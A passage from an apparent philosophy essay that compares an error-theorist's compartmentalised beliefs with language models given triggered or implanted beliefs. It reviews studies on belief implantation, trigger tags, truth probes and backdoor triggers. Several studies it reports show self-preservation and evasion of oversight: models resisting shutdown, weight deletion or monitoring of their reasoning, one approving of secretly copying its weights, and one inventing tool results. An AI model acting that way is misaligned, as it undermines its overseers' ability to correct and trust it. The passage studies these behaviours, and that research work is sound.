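Elga and Rayo also do not conclude that the model believes error theory. They reject the rule that someone believes whatever they have access to for some task, although Lewis tentatively accepted a similar rule for knowledge. They think the relation between belief and access is too messy for any simple principle.

Fragmentation also doesn't defend conservationists against Lutz's charge of irrationality. Rayo and Elga argue in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* that rationality often requires people to follow trains of thought that make their minds more unified, but Errol is supposed to avoid one such train of thought for life.

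### Between belief and disbelief

Elga and Rayo use an idea from Eric Schwitzgebel as a rough guide to when someone believes something. Each belief goes with a cluster of dispositions to act and react in ways that ordinary people regard as characteristic of it. Someone with only part of the cluster may be in between believing and not believing. Schwitzgebel gives the example of Juliet in a 2010 paper. She has studied the evidence on race and intelligence and argues sincerely that there are no racial differences in intelligence, but her spontaneous reactions are systematically racist. When she helps to hire an office manager, the black applicants never seem to her to be the brightest, even when they are.

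An in-between state differs from uncertainty. Juliet does not hesitate when she argues for equality, nor does the witness in front of the line-up. The gated model is confident in everyday conversations that killing is wrong, and equally confident in the seminar that nothing is wrong. If it were unsure about morality, we would expect it to hesitate in both contexts.

Suikkanen objects to dispositional theories of belief because people with the same belief may behave quite differently. Someone who believes that it is hot outside will normally dress lightly, but will put on a coat if they want to be even hotter. The objection targets a version on which one or a few dispositions can be enough for belief, so it is probably less damaging to Schwitzgebel's, where no single disposition has to decide the matter. It is still a reason to be careful about inferring a model's beliefs from its behaviour.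 A model that refuses to write the misleading advertisement may be avoiding fraud because fraud is illegal, whatever it believes about wrongness.

The gated model's place between belief and disbelief depends on how its dispositions divide between the contexts. It treats killing as wrong in nearly all its conversations, so it comes close to believing that killing is wrong and is far from believing error theory. Joyce's test gives the opposite result because it counts only the seminar. Juliet could also count as believing in racial equality under this test, since she affirms it when she is thinking most carefully. Much of the disagreement about the gated model is therefore about whether one context has special authority over what someone believes.

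The table gives the verdict on the gated model that follows from each account.

| Account of belief | Does the model believe that killing is wrong? | Does it believe that nothing is wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Joyce's | No, it make-believes it | Yes, in every context |
| Olson's | Yes, in everyday life | Yes, though it attends to this only in the seminar |
| Belief must respond to accepted evidence | No, if the judgment persists despite arguments the model accepts | Yes, if its assent responds to arguments |
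| Belief needs only a weak tendency to respond to evidence | Yes, if enough evidence would eventually dislodge the judgment | Yes, on the same condition |
| Lewis's fragments | Yes, in the fragment that guides everyday conversation | Yes, in the fragment that guides the seminar |
| Access tables | The information is available for everyday tasks, but this alone does not settle what the model believes | The information is available for philosophical discussion, with the same reservation |
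| Schwitzgebel's | In between, but close to yes | In between, but close to no |

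## Tests of whether a model believes what it says under a trigger

Most of these accounts of belief require more than an assertion. A model that says in the seminar that nothing is wrong might believe it, might be playing a part, or might only have learned to produce those words, and it could answer "Is anything wrong?" the same way in all three cases. Researchers face this difficulty even with much simpler claims, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F. They therefore examine what else the model does and what happens inside it.

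### Implanting a false claim

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false claims in models and measured how far the models treated those claims like facts from their original training. Their main method was synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on many generated documents written as if a claim were true.

For the cake claim, the researchers started with a several-paragraph description of a world where bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. A language model then proposed kinds of documents that might exist in that world, such as textbooks and news articles, and wrote and revised the documents. The researchers mixed 40,000 of these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama-3.3-70B to predict the text. Since the training data were documents, not conversations, the model had to generalize the claim to its answers without example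 conversations.

A model trained on paraphrases of the original description did about as well on direct questions about the claim as one trained on varied documents. It did much worse on questions about the claim's remote consequences, so a model can evidently learn to state a claim without learning to reason from it.

For comparison, the researchers tried two methods that take less compute. One put the claim in a persuasive system prompt. The other, mechanistic editing, changed the weights that link a subject to a fact about it. They tested all three methods on 24 false claims, ranging from plausible inventions about recent events to absurdities such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance.

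### Remote inferences, challenges and probes

Slocum and colleagues' first test is whether the model uses the claim when nobody mentions it. They asked the model with the cake claim to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Models with the claim in their prompt and models trained on documents both used it in such tasks, though the absurd claims did less well in the practical ones. Mechanistic editing mostly failed. This test rules out mere repetition but not pretence, because a model pretending to believe the claim could also work out what follows from it.

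The second test is whether the claim survives a challenge. Slocum and colleagues told the model that someone had just fine-tuned it on something false, and told it to answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that contained the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often gave the claim up. Models trained on documents usually kept it unless it was absurd, and sometimes tried to persuade the opposing model. Longer reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens, made almost no difference. The researchers suspect that current training gives models little reason to question what they firmly believe.

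This test treats a model's resistance to changing its position as a sign of belief. That is compatible with Suikkanen's requirement about evidence as long as the model rejects what its opponent offers, but a model whose position no evidence could change would easily pass the test and still fail the requirement.

The third test uses a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of a model's internal activations. Slocum and colleagues trained probes to separate true from false answers to general-knowledge questions, then applied them to the implanted claims. In the document-trained models, the probes mostly classified the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false. The probes did the same in the prompted models, even though those models often backed down when challenged, so a truth probe can't establish belief by itself.

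A stricter version of the third test gave a different result. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, and trained probes to detect any difference between the false claims and the true ones. The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods and missed only the most plausible ones. This does not show that the model disbelieved the claims they identified. One probe seemed to respond partly to how normal a statement was, and the synthetic documents used more words of surprise than ordinary web pages do.

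### Using a claim in one task and rejecting it in another

The model that had learned the false law of gravity used the law to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Nobody designed this division. On Elga and Rayo's approach, the law would be available to the model for solving problems but not for criticizing texts. Joyce would presumably say that the model only make-believes the law, since it rejects the law in the more critical task.

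Slocum and colleagues also built a trigger into their recipe to stop the model from bringing up cakes in unrelated conversations. They put the same short tag before every synthetic document and left it out of the text the model learned to predict. This largely worked, and the model still gave the implanted answer when asked about the subject, so the tag mainly affected when the model mentioned the claim. However, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) leaves the tag out of the same recipe because training with it ties the knowledge to a trigger and partly suppresses that knowledge when the trigger is absent.

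Another variation bears more directly on the difference between belief and pretence. The researchers trained a model on conversations with a system prompt that listed the false claims, said they were false, and told the model to pretend they were true. When they removed the prompt, the model no longer held the claims. But when they only labelled every document as false, the model still came to believe all but the absurd claims. They suggest that, because the model was told to pretend, training could change something other than what it says in its normal character.

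If that is right, one could build a fictionalist model by training it on conversations in which it knowingly pretends that lying is wrong. For a conservationist model, documents that take for granted that lying is wrong would be a better starting point. But Slocum and colleagues tested only factual claims, and they list normative beliefs among the things their work leaves open.

### A model that accepts whatever its tag says

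Synthetic document fine-tuning normally needs a new training run for each set of claims, and the resulting model believes them with or without a trigger. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model that would believe any claim placed in a tag in its system prompt and return to its usual beliefs when the tag was removed. This is the closest experiment so far to a belief that a trigger can turn on and off.

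Each training document followed a tag containing a claim that the document took for granted. For example, one tag contained the claim that the Juno probe had found Jupiter's Great Red Spot gone, and the document was a wistful farewell to the storm. The model, Qwen3-8B, learned to predict the document but not the tag. The main training set covered 1,025 claims and almost 500,000 documents. Some of the claims were true, so that the model would not learn to associate the tag with falsehood.

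The remaining 5.6% of the training set was conversations, including ordinary requests answered by the original model. These requests had no tag, an empty tag, or a tag whose claim was unrelated to the request, and they served the same purpose as the clean number lists in Clarke and colleagues' experiment. When Sutradhar and Roger trained on documents alone, the leakage rate without a tag was at least 0.56, compared with 0.10 for models that had learned a single claim in the usual way. All three learning rates they tried made the model accept a tagged claim, but the two higher rates also made it accept the claim without a tag.

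Sutradhar and Roger measure success with a "belief rate", the share of answers that act on the claim without mentioning the tag or the prompt as its source, even in the model's reasoning. Excluding answers that mention the source matters because the original model often goes along with a tagged claim while saying where it came from. On simple questions about claims that had not appeared in training, the rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 claims, and 0.86 after training on 10,000.

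These unseen claims came from the same generator as the training claims. The rate was lower on claims from two public datasets, where it rose from about 0.16 with 100 training claims to about 0.6 with 4,000. The automated judge could also be lenient. It passed one answer in which the model's reasoning dated the invention of Python "as per the given account", though the question had used similar words.

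The trained model also did well on some of the tests of remote inference. Given a tag with the claim that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995, it began "I remember that Apple was founded in 1995" and calculated the company's age from that date. On causal questions and rough estimates, its belief rate came close to that of models trained on one claim each. It did worse on practical tasks such as debugging code, where it cited the prompt far more often. It also did worse on events after the end of its original training data. It had no other information about those events, so it tended to attribute the claim to the context.

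### Push-back and a stage that trained for the test

When challenged, models abandoned the tagged claims more often than claims implanted one at a time. Sutradhar and Roger asked the model whether a claim was accurate, then said that it contradicted reliable sources, and then said that they had checked authoritative references and the model should correct itself. In a run with 80 claims, the trained model still held the claim after both rebuttals in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model with the claim in its prompt.

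Sutradhar and Roger then added a stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded answers for acting on the tagged claim without naming the tag or the system prompt as its source. After this stage, the model held its claims in 55% of the push-back conversations, and its belief rate almost matched that of the single-claim models on some tests. But the training rewarded nearly the same behavior that the belief rate measures. As Sutradhar and Roger point out, the model may have learned to stop mentioning the tag without believing the claim any more than before. The increase from 0.09 to 0.86 is better evidence because it came from training on documents and conversations before this stage.

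### A readout of words for falsehood

Since behaviour could be misleading here, Sutradhar and Roger also examined the model's activations with a "Jacobian lens", which translates activations in the middle of a network into the words they tend to promote in its output. At each position, they counted how many of the ten strongest words meant something like "false", "mistaken" or "confused", in English or Chinese. The table gives the average count at the end of the tag, just after the model has read the claim.

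| Model | Claim in the tag | Words for falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| original | false | 0.534 |
| original | true | 0.007 |
| trained on one false claim | that claim | 0.006 |
| trained on one false claim | other false claims | 0.324 |
| trained to accept tagged claims | false | 0.013 |
| trained to accept tagged claims | true | 0.010 |

The original model shows clear signs of treating a false claim as false, but the model trained to accept tagged claims shows almost none. Fitting a new lens to each trained model gave the same result, so the difference was not caused by the old lens failing on the trained models.

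However, when the researchers put false statements in the system prompt *without* the tag, the trained models' counts were already low, between 0.31 and 0.34, compared with 1.74 for the original model. Training had made words for falsehood rarer in general, and the tag removed most of those that remained. The readout is also of little use for judging individual claims. Before the reinforcement stage, claims with a higher count were no less likely to survive push-back (correlation 0.03). After that stage they were less likely to survive (−0.37), but its results are the hardest to trust.

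It is also unclear whether the method works on more capable models. Sutradhar and Roger used models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The largest, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on about 90% of the tagged claims, but it did so without citing the prompt in no more than 20% of cases, so it was mostly following the tag. After the reinforcement stage, this model was also tested in a scenario where it could blackmail an executive. A tagged statement that the situation was real made no clear difference to what it did. Sutradhar and Roger do not claim that the model believes what the tag says about its own circumstances.

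The model's belief also has a different source from Errol's. Errol believes error theory because of arguments he remembers when he enters the seminar, whereas the model gets a claim it didn't see in training from the tag itself. Training has stored a readiness to believe the tag, which makes the model more like a person who trusts one newspaper completely than one who holds a particular view on certain occasions. Claims in the training documents are a closer match to Errol's case, because the model could have learned those and kept them inactive. The results without a tag suggest that training can do this at a suitable learning rate.

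### Right answers behind false ones

Earlier research found something quite different inside models that give false answers on cue. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". In one set of questions, the model had to say whether a sum was right, and it learned to accept sums whose first digit was one too high when the prompt contained "Bob".

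The researchers trained linear probes only on Alice's prompts, then applied them to Bob's. In the middle layers, the probes generally still found the correct answer when the model gave the wrong one. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between a probe that follows Bob's errors and one that follows the truth, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train the probe. In later layers, the probes sometimes matched the model's output instead. The model seems to work out the right answer and then give a different one because the prompt is Bob's.

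Some of the prompts, though, asked whether *Bob thinks* that a city is in the northern hemisphere. If Bob is wrong, a model that reports his opinion is still telling the truth, so it isn't necessarily saying something it disbelieves.

In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar effect in models prompted to lie. Llama-3.1-8B classified 97% of simple statements correctly when instructed to be truthful and 10% when instructed to be deceptive. In both cases, probes could predict its answer from activations in the middle layers. Long and colleagues infer that the model keeps the facts and switches the answer late. But the probes were trained to predict the model's answer, and if a model lies consistently, its answer is always the opposite of the truth. A probe could therefore predict the answer either by detecting the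 truth and reversing it or by detecting the lie directly, so this result doesn't show whether the middle layers still represent the truth or have already switched to the false answer.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that a probe for truth can mislead when it is trained in only one context. In the paper's game, the prompt states whether a flag is 0 or 1, and the model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. One version of Gemma-2-9B learned through rewards to lie to the rival every time. A probe scores 1 if it ranks true above false perfectly, 0.5 at chance, and 0 if it gets the order exactly backwards. A probe trained on conversations with the ally scored 0.006 on conversations with the rival, as if the model had come to represent the falsehood as true. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000.

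With the ally, the true value and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained on those cases may be tracking either. The game was very simple, and since the prompt stated the value, the successful probe may have read a copy of that value. Jayabahu also stresses that a probe can recover information the model does not use. Even so, the lesson about training data applies directly to the error-theoretic model. A probe trained only on everyday moral conversations might track what the model is supposed to say about morality, and if its readings reversed in the seminar, we could not tell whether the model's beliefs had changed.

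### How far the two findings conflict

The truth can still be read from the quirky models when they say something false, so training seems to have confined only what they say to one context. In Sutradhar and Roger's tag model, almost no sign remains that the claim is false, so it looks more like a case where training confined what the model takes to be true.

The training data plausibly explain the difference. Mallen and colleagues trained their quirky models on short answers, which a model can get right by changing its answer at the last moment. Sutradhar and Roger's documents elaborate each claim in many ways, and a model can probably predict them more easily by treating the claim as true throughout. Adding short questions and answers without reasoning did not raise the belief rate in their experiments. An error-theoretic model trained only to answer "no" when a philosopher asks whether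 anything is morally wrong would probably resemble the quirky models.

But the two studies also measured different things. Mallen and colleagues looked for the right answer, while Sutradhar and Roger looked for words expressing rejection. A network could contain the information that Apple was founded in 1976 without that information producing the word "false" when the tag says 1995. A proper comparison would require training probes for the true facts in the tag model, using prompts with and without the tag.

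Role-play could also explain why the sign of falsehood disappears. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a direction in Gemma 3's activations that separated factual from non-factual answers. After a conversation in which the model spoke as a believer in chakras, its answers about chakras had swapped sides along this direction, while general science questions were mostly unaffected. When the model played both sides of an argument about whether it was conscious, the representation switched back and forth with the speaker. An openly fictional story had much less effect.

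Lampinen and colleagues attribute these changes to the role the model is playing, not to a change of belief. Their role-playing model resembles Jaquet and Naar's absorbed film-goer. If absorption alone can remove the internal signs of disbelief, the case that the tag model believes what it says rests mainly on its remote inferences and its resistance to challenge, and the results there are mixed.

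Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that it is often unclear whether a context makes a model lie or changes what it believes, even when the model has been fine-tuned for the purpose. They also raise a third possibility, that triggered behaviour is only a conditioned reflex. A dog may whine at the door because whining gets it into the garden, without any idea of what its owner thinks. One can test for a reflex by changing the circumstances and seeing whether the behaviour adapts sensibly.

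One could test the error-theoretic model by asking it in the seminar whether the abolition of slavery was moral progress, or what a moral expert would know, without mentioning error theory. A model that had only learned a reflex might answer like someone who doesn't hold error theory. One could then raise a serious objection to error theory and, separately, just ask "Are you sure?", since a model that believed the theory should respond differently to the two.

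The internal test would be most useful in everyday conversation, when the model tells the seller that hiding the faulty brakes would be wrong. A fictionalist model might then show signs of treating its own advice as false, whereas a conservationist model should not. An absorbed fictionalist might not show these signs either, so only their presence would be informative. Existing tools would need some adjustment. A truth probe needs examples labelled true and false, but error theorists dispute that "stealing is wrong" is true. Sutradhar and Roger's lens avoids that problem, but its list of words for falsehood includes "wrong", which would appear in almost any conversation about ethics.

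## What happens when models are trained to assert a philosophical claim

In the backdoor experiments, the model learned from its training data where a behaviour should stop. Errol came to accept error theory by writing a dissertation on it, which would not normally have taught him how to answer Rachel. The closest comparison to his case would be a model that learns to assert a philosophical claim from examples that never show when to set the claim aside. Researchers have trained such models on claims about consciousness and the self, though apparently not on error theory.

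### Six hundred answers about consciousness

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 normally denies being conscious. In *Consciousness Cluster*, Chua, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned it on 600 short examples in which it says that it is conscious and has feelings, but still calls itself an AI. They take no position on whether any model is conscious. To see what else changed, they tested 20 preferences that the examples never mention, using single questions and longer conversations run by an automated auditor.

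The trained model sometimes expressed sadness about shutdown, and it objected to having its weights deleted or its persona changed. It wanted more autonomy and memory that lasts between conversations, disliked having its reasoning monitored, and said that it deserved moral consideration. But it showed no clear change in its attitude to having a body or to red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, so the training did not simply make it want whatever a human might want.

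The trained model's behaviour changed less than its stated opinions. In one task, a simulated user asked for help with a proposal to analyse the reasoning of AI systems for safety purposes. When the user asked for the model's own contribution, it sometimes openly added clauses to limit this surveillance. Chua and colleagues saw no sabotage. The model continued to help with tasks that it described as conflicting with its preferences, and acted on those preferences only when explicitly invited to. In a separate test for emergent misalignment, it expressed a desire for unlimited autonomy in response to one of ten prompts, and its stated reason was to continue assisting users.

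An error theorist might find this reassuring, since a new philosophical claim changed many of the model's opinions without disrupting its work. However, most of the tests measured what the model said rather than what it did, which Chua and colleagues list as a limitation.

One control model, trained to say that it was running on a toaster, did not differ significantly from the original, so training a model to describe itself oddly is not enough to produce the effect. Some readers of the study's online summary suspected that the effect came from training GPT-4.1 on answers it would never have written itself. One of the researchers then trained the model on its own answers, and the effect became stronger, perhaps because those answers were longer and contained more about consciousness.

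Two open models, Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1, showed a weaker effect in the same directions. Another reader pointed out that DeepSeek hardly changed on most of the questions about safety research in the longer conversations, and that the error bars were based on only six observations. Claude Opus 4.0 and 4.1, which say they are unsure whether they are conscious, resembled the trained GPT-4.1 on several preferences without any fine-tuning. This fits the idea that such claims and preferences occur together, but Anthropic may have trained some of the preferences directly.

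### Inference, role-play or imitation

One explanation is that the trained model drew conclusions from its new premise. A reader tested this by asking the original GPT-4.1 how people should treat an AI that was certainly conscious. On a scale from −5 (bad) to 5 (good), it rated greater autonomy 4, permanent deletion −4, monitoring of its reasoning −2 and red-teaming 0. These ratings correlated strongly (0.77) with the trained model's preferences. If this explanation is right, GPT-4.1 already had views about conscious AIs, and training only taught it that it was one. The test used only one answer to one prompt, but it is a clever way to predict which other preferences a model will adopt when it is trained to assert a claim.

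A second explanation is role-play. When Chua and colleagues simply prompted GPT-4.1 to act as if it were conscious, its preferences generally moved in the same directions, and further. This does not establish that role-play is the explanation, because the model could also be drawing conclusions from the premise in the prompt. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, favours a similar account of emergent misalignment. He thinks fine-tuning sometimes changes which character the model takes itself to be playing, according to a summary of an interview by Zershaaneh Qureshi.

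The model might also be imitating human writing, in which nearly everyone who claims to be conscious is human and wants to live and be left alone. Two results count against the simplest version of this explanation. The trained GPT-4.1 always described itself as an AI when asked, and a model trained to say that it was a conscious *human* behaved somewhat differently. The model could still be imitating stories about conscious machines, but in many of them the machine turns on people, and the trained model was friendly. Chua and colleagues do not know why it was friendly.

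The three explanations predict much the same preferences in a model trained to assert a claim about consciousness. Training a model to assert error theory would distinguish them better. A model that drew only valid conclusions would still have plenty of reasons not to hide the faulty brakes. One that played a fictional nihilist might write the misleading advertisement, and one that imitated philosophers would behave much as before outside philosophical discussions.

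### Claims about what "I" refers to

Hao and Ho's *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* (2026) provides better evidence for inference because it varied the claim. They trained five open models to identify with one of five things: their weights, the process currently running, their family of related models, their goal, or their preferences. Each version of the claim had 1,200 questions and answers about what "I" refers to and what would end it. They filtered out anything that stated or implied a preference, an intention or a value judgment.

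The models then had to decide whether to approve proposed changes. One set of proposals would permanently end the thing the model identified with. Another set would shut the model down and give its work to a substitute that was either identical or unrelated to it.

| The model identifies with | Rise in refusals to let that thing end (percentage points) | Accepts an identical substitute | Accepts an unrelated substitute |
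|---|---|---|---|
| its weights | 45 | 74% | 18% |
| the running process | 52 | 11% | 5% |
| its model family | 27 | 74% | 28% |
| its goal | 8 | 95% | 52% |
| its preferences | 24 | 84% | 13% |
| nothing in particular (original models) | – | 47% | 58% |

Refusals fell in 14 of 20 comparisons where a proposal would end something the model did not identify with, so training did not make the models protective of everything about themselves. The model that identified with its weights objected to their deletion, but usually accepted it if an identical copy remained elsewhere. The model that identified with the running process did not accept any substitute it was offered. This pattern follows naturally from the models' definitions of themselves, and a general imitation of the human fear of death would not produce it.

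But this follows only with the further premise that it would be bad for "I" to end. That premise appears nowhere in the training data, so the models must have supplied it themselves. Hao and Ho also trained each version with a single random seed, and all their tests were forced choices in imagined situations. The models had no tools to copy or protect anything.

The effect of "Nothing is wrong" would likewise depend on a model's existing reasons for acting. Error theory removes the model's reason for refusing to hide the faulty brakes if it refuses only because hiding them is wrong, but not if it refuses because the buyer might be killed. Two models that gave the same everyday advice might therefore respond very differently to the same seminar.

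### Spread by association

Some changes are hard to explain as inferences. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs and values*, studied three small models from the Llama and Gemma families. They changed the models' internal activity in two ways, rather than training the models on a claim. One method removed a pattern that refusals of unsafe requests depend on. The other, called steering, added a pattern that makes a model more likely to agree that it is conscious. The researchers then asked the models to rate, from 0 to 10, how much various things have minds, and compared the answers with those of 500 people.

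| Mind attributed to | Original models | Refusal pattern removed | Steered towards consciousness | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the model itself | 2.17 | 4.77 | 7.04 | – |
| animals | 4.04 | 5.59 | 7.54 | 6.25 |
| chatbots | 2.41 | 4.39 | 6.95 | 2.57 |
| technology | 1.88 | 3.66 | 6.82 | 1.86 |
| humans | 7.00 | 7.57 | 7.11 | – |

Steering also raised spiritual belief. Average belief in God rose from 4.58 to 5.01 on a scale from 1 to 6, and endorsement of supernatural claims rose from 1.20 to 2.11 on a scale from 0 to 3. Kim and colleagues say that steering made the models' answers to a large American survey more like people's, and it did on questions such as life after death. But the word "restores" in their title is too strong for the ratings of minds, because the steered models came closer to people's view of animals but moved much further from people's view of chatbots and technology.

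A language model being conscious would not imply that God exists. But people who see minds in non-human things also tend to hold spiritual beliefs, as Kim and colleagues note, and the models may have learned that association from human text. The steering pattern may also contain something broader than a claim about the self, such as a tendency to agree, though the almost unchanged rating for humans is evidence against this. If trained claims spread in the same way, a model trained to assert error theory might become more cynical or less religious, even though error theory implies neither.

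### Experiments on ethical and political views

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have trained a model to argue for error theory or moral nihilism and then measured its behavior, though several come close.

The blogger 1a3orn (2025), in *Ethics-Based Refusals Without Ethics-Based Refusal Training*, trained a model with 12 billion parameters to answer as a Catholic. The 6,000 training examples included ordinary questions, statements of Catholic belief, and a few refusals unrelated to morality, such as refusing to answer gibberish. None of the examples showed a refusal on moral grounds, but the model refused about 80% of about 40 requests that a Catholic would find objectionable, and only 8% of unrelated ones. When trained without the non-moral refusals, it refused only 17% of the objectionable requests. Apparently, a model can fail to act on what it asserts simply because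 it has not learned that it can refuse.

Many existing texts show Catholics refusing things, so 1a3orn also invented a religion, Gramenism, which worships grass and forbids monoculture. A model trained on Gramenist answers refused about 60% of the requests that conflicted with the religion, including one for help with planting a single-species lawn. The training also affected its answers on other subjects. Asked why liberal economics is false, the model answered that liberal economics is a spiritual monoculture. These experiments are small and an automated judge scored them, but they suggest that training a model on moral assertions can change its behavior.

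Training a model on how to respond can also change which ethical theory it endorses. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models on responses to harmful requests, with the responses rewritten to follow different ethical theories. The model trained on responses that followed consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, later agreed more with utilitarian statements than with statements about absolute duties. The model trained on Kantian responses showed the opposite preference. This happened even when the harmful requests were all about harassment or all about illegal acts. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports a similar spread after training on liberal or conservative conversations. The shifts were smaller on questions further from the training topics, but still appeared on a task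 that measured gender bias.

*Learning new facts can change LLM behaviour* reports the most suggestive result for conservationists. Its author trained Qwen3-32B on 6,903 documents about an invented research consortium, which announces in 2027 that advanced AI systems are moral persons. The trained model scored highly on Slocum and colleagues' tests of belief depth. In interviews about AI welfare, it called itself a moral person, and in one it approved of secretly copying its weights to avoid deletion. Yet in five workplace scenarios, including one where a human and an AI needed the same scarce resource, it behaved much like the original model. A sixth scenario was hard to interpret because the trained model kept inventing the results of software tools.

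Nobody trained the model to have this boundary, which falls roughly between discussing a philosophical claim and doing a job. But the model may have failed to recall the claim while working. When a user wanted to delete an annoying AI model, the trained model raised no objection until the user mentioned that the AI was a "long-horizon agent", a phrase from the training documents. It then began to consider whether deletion would be like ending a person's life. Olson might count this forgetting as a form of compartmentalization, since Olson thinks error theorists don't attend to their theory in everyday life. But if a single phrase can bring the claim back to mind, this kind of compartmentalization would not protect Errol's friendships for long. The evidence is also thin, with five conversations per scenario and sometimes only four with the original model for comparison.

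All these experiments added a commitment to a model or replaced one with another. Accepting error theory would remove a whole class of commitments, and the loss of a moral belief may not spread in the same way as the gain of one.

### A proposed experiment on error theory

Nobody has yet carried out the experiment proposed here. It would compare four versions of the same model, each starting from the original weights.

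| Version | Seminar discussions | Other training data |
|---|---|---|
| error theory alone | defend error theory | none |
| error theory with contrast | defend error theory | matched everyday moral conversations |
| error theory with unrelated data | defend error theory | cookery, programming and other requests, in the same quantity |
| realist control | defend moral realism | none |

Moral realism is the view that some moral judgments are true regardless of what anyone thinks. The realist discussions should use the same questions as the error-theoretic ones, with answers of similar length and tone. If resources allow, the realist control should also have versions with the two kinds of added data.

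The seminar discussions should contain no advice, refusals or statements of preference, so that any change in conduct has to come from the philosophical claim. Hao and Ho's filtering is a good example of how to do this. The questions should also ask what is true, not for the best case for one side. One of the traits in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) is "performative advocacy", the willingness to argue for positions the model does not hold. If a model treated every seminar as a debating exercise, it would learn to do this well, and we could then learn nothing from its everyday judgments about whether it believes error theory.

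The realist control is needed because training on any kind of moral argument may change a model. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) found that rewarding models for the quality of their moral arguments made their verdicts more decisive but no better. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) found that internal adjustments meant to favour Kantian or utilitarian reasoning were interchangeable. A change that follows training on error theory therefore need not be due to error theory. Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026) faced a similar problem in *When AI Says It Feels*, where they trained small models to express feelings. They compared these models with others trained on the reversed reward, so that any general damage from training would cancel out. The main measure here would be the difference between the error-theoretic model and its realist counterpart, and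 comparing both with the original model would show which of them had changed.

Each version would then take four kinds of test.

- **Seminar answers.** The model meets unfamiliar objections to error theory and arguments that quietly assume that something is wrong.
- **Everyday judgments.** Users ask for moral advice in calm, ordinary language. Judges record the verdict and the reason separately, since a model may keep its verdicts while it stops mentioning wrongness.
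- **Agentic conduct.** The model manages advertisements for a car dealer, using software tools. An inspection report in one folder shows that a car's brakes have failed, and the dealer wants the advertisement published by noon. The score is how often the published text leaves out the fault.
- **Mixed prompts.** The model prepares an anthology of papers on metaethics for publication and finds that one author never gave permission. The subject is philosophical, but the decision is practical.

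Asking a model how it would behave can't replace the agentic test. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) found in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* that some models with emergent misalignment produce harmful outputs while identifying themselves as aligned.

The tests would need to be large. If the realist model hides the fault in 1% of cases and the error-theoretic model in 3%, a standard calculation shows that an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires roughly 770 independent answers from each. Repeated answers to one scenario are not independent, so the tests should use many scenarios. Each version also needs several training runs, since Dubiński and colleagues found large differences between runs that varied only in their random seed. Using only one open model would also be risky, because the consciousness effects were much weaker outside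 GPT-4.1.

All four tests should be repeated after further training, preferably at several points. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained a model on documents associating AI with compassion for animals. It scored 77% on a test of such compassion, against 40% for a model trained on questions and answers, but this advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated training. According to *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), training a compassionate model to be generally helpful damaged its moral reasoning, while training it on code did not. The proposed experiment should therefore include both kinds of further training.

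Clarke and colleagues' regression model predicts that training on error theory alone will spread the claim to most moral conversations, and that adding the matched conversations will confine it to the seminar. Results from the model that learned about moral persons suggest instead that the claim might stay in the seminar without the matched conversations. If it did, and the seminar answers were still good, that would support the strongest of the three conclusions, that confinement comes about easily. If the seminar answers were poor, the result would show only that the model had not learned much.

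If the error-theoretic model hides more faults than its realist counterpart, a version of the test used on GPT-4.1's views about conscious AIs could help explain why. Before training, researchers would ask the original model what error theory implies about each scenario and, separately, what a nihilist in a novel would do. They could then compare the trained model's choices with both sets of answers.

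## Where the comparison with the error theorist fails

Even if the proposed experiment produced a model that confined error theory to the seminar, the result would be evidence about Errol only to the extent that he resembles the model. He differs from it in at least seven ways. These differences do not all count against the same conclusion, so we have to judge separately whether each one weakens the claim that confinement is possible, that it lasts, or that it happens easily.

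### A subject that can come up anywhere

Unlike the "DEPLOYMENT" tag, which never appears by accident, doubts about morality can come up unplanned. As Jaquet and Naar point out, metaethics is not only for philosophers. Anyone who wonders whether there are objective moral truths is doing it, and ordinary people occasionally do. A parent who forbids a teenager to lie about a party may soon be discussing metaethics.

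The best reply is that a trigger doesn't have to be an arbitrary string. It can be a topic, as in the recipe experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, or a kind of remark. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) worked with a model that answers like a computer terminal whenever the user adds a personal aside in brackets, for instance that a friend mentioned the subject yesterday. The model learned this even though such an aside, like a doubt about morality, can come up in any conversation.

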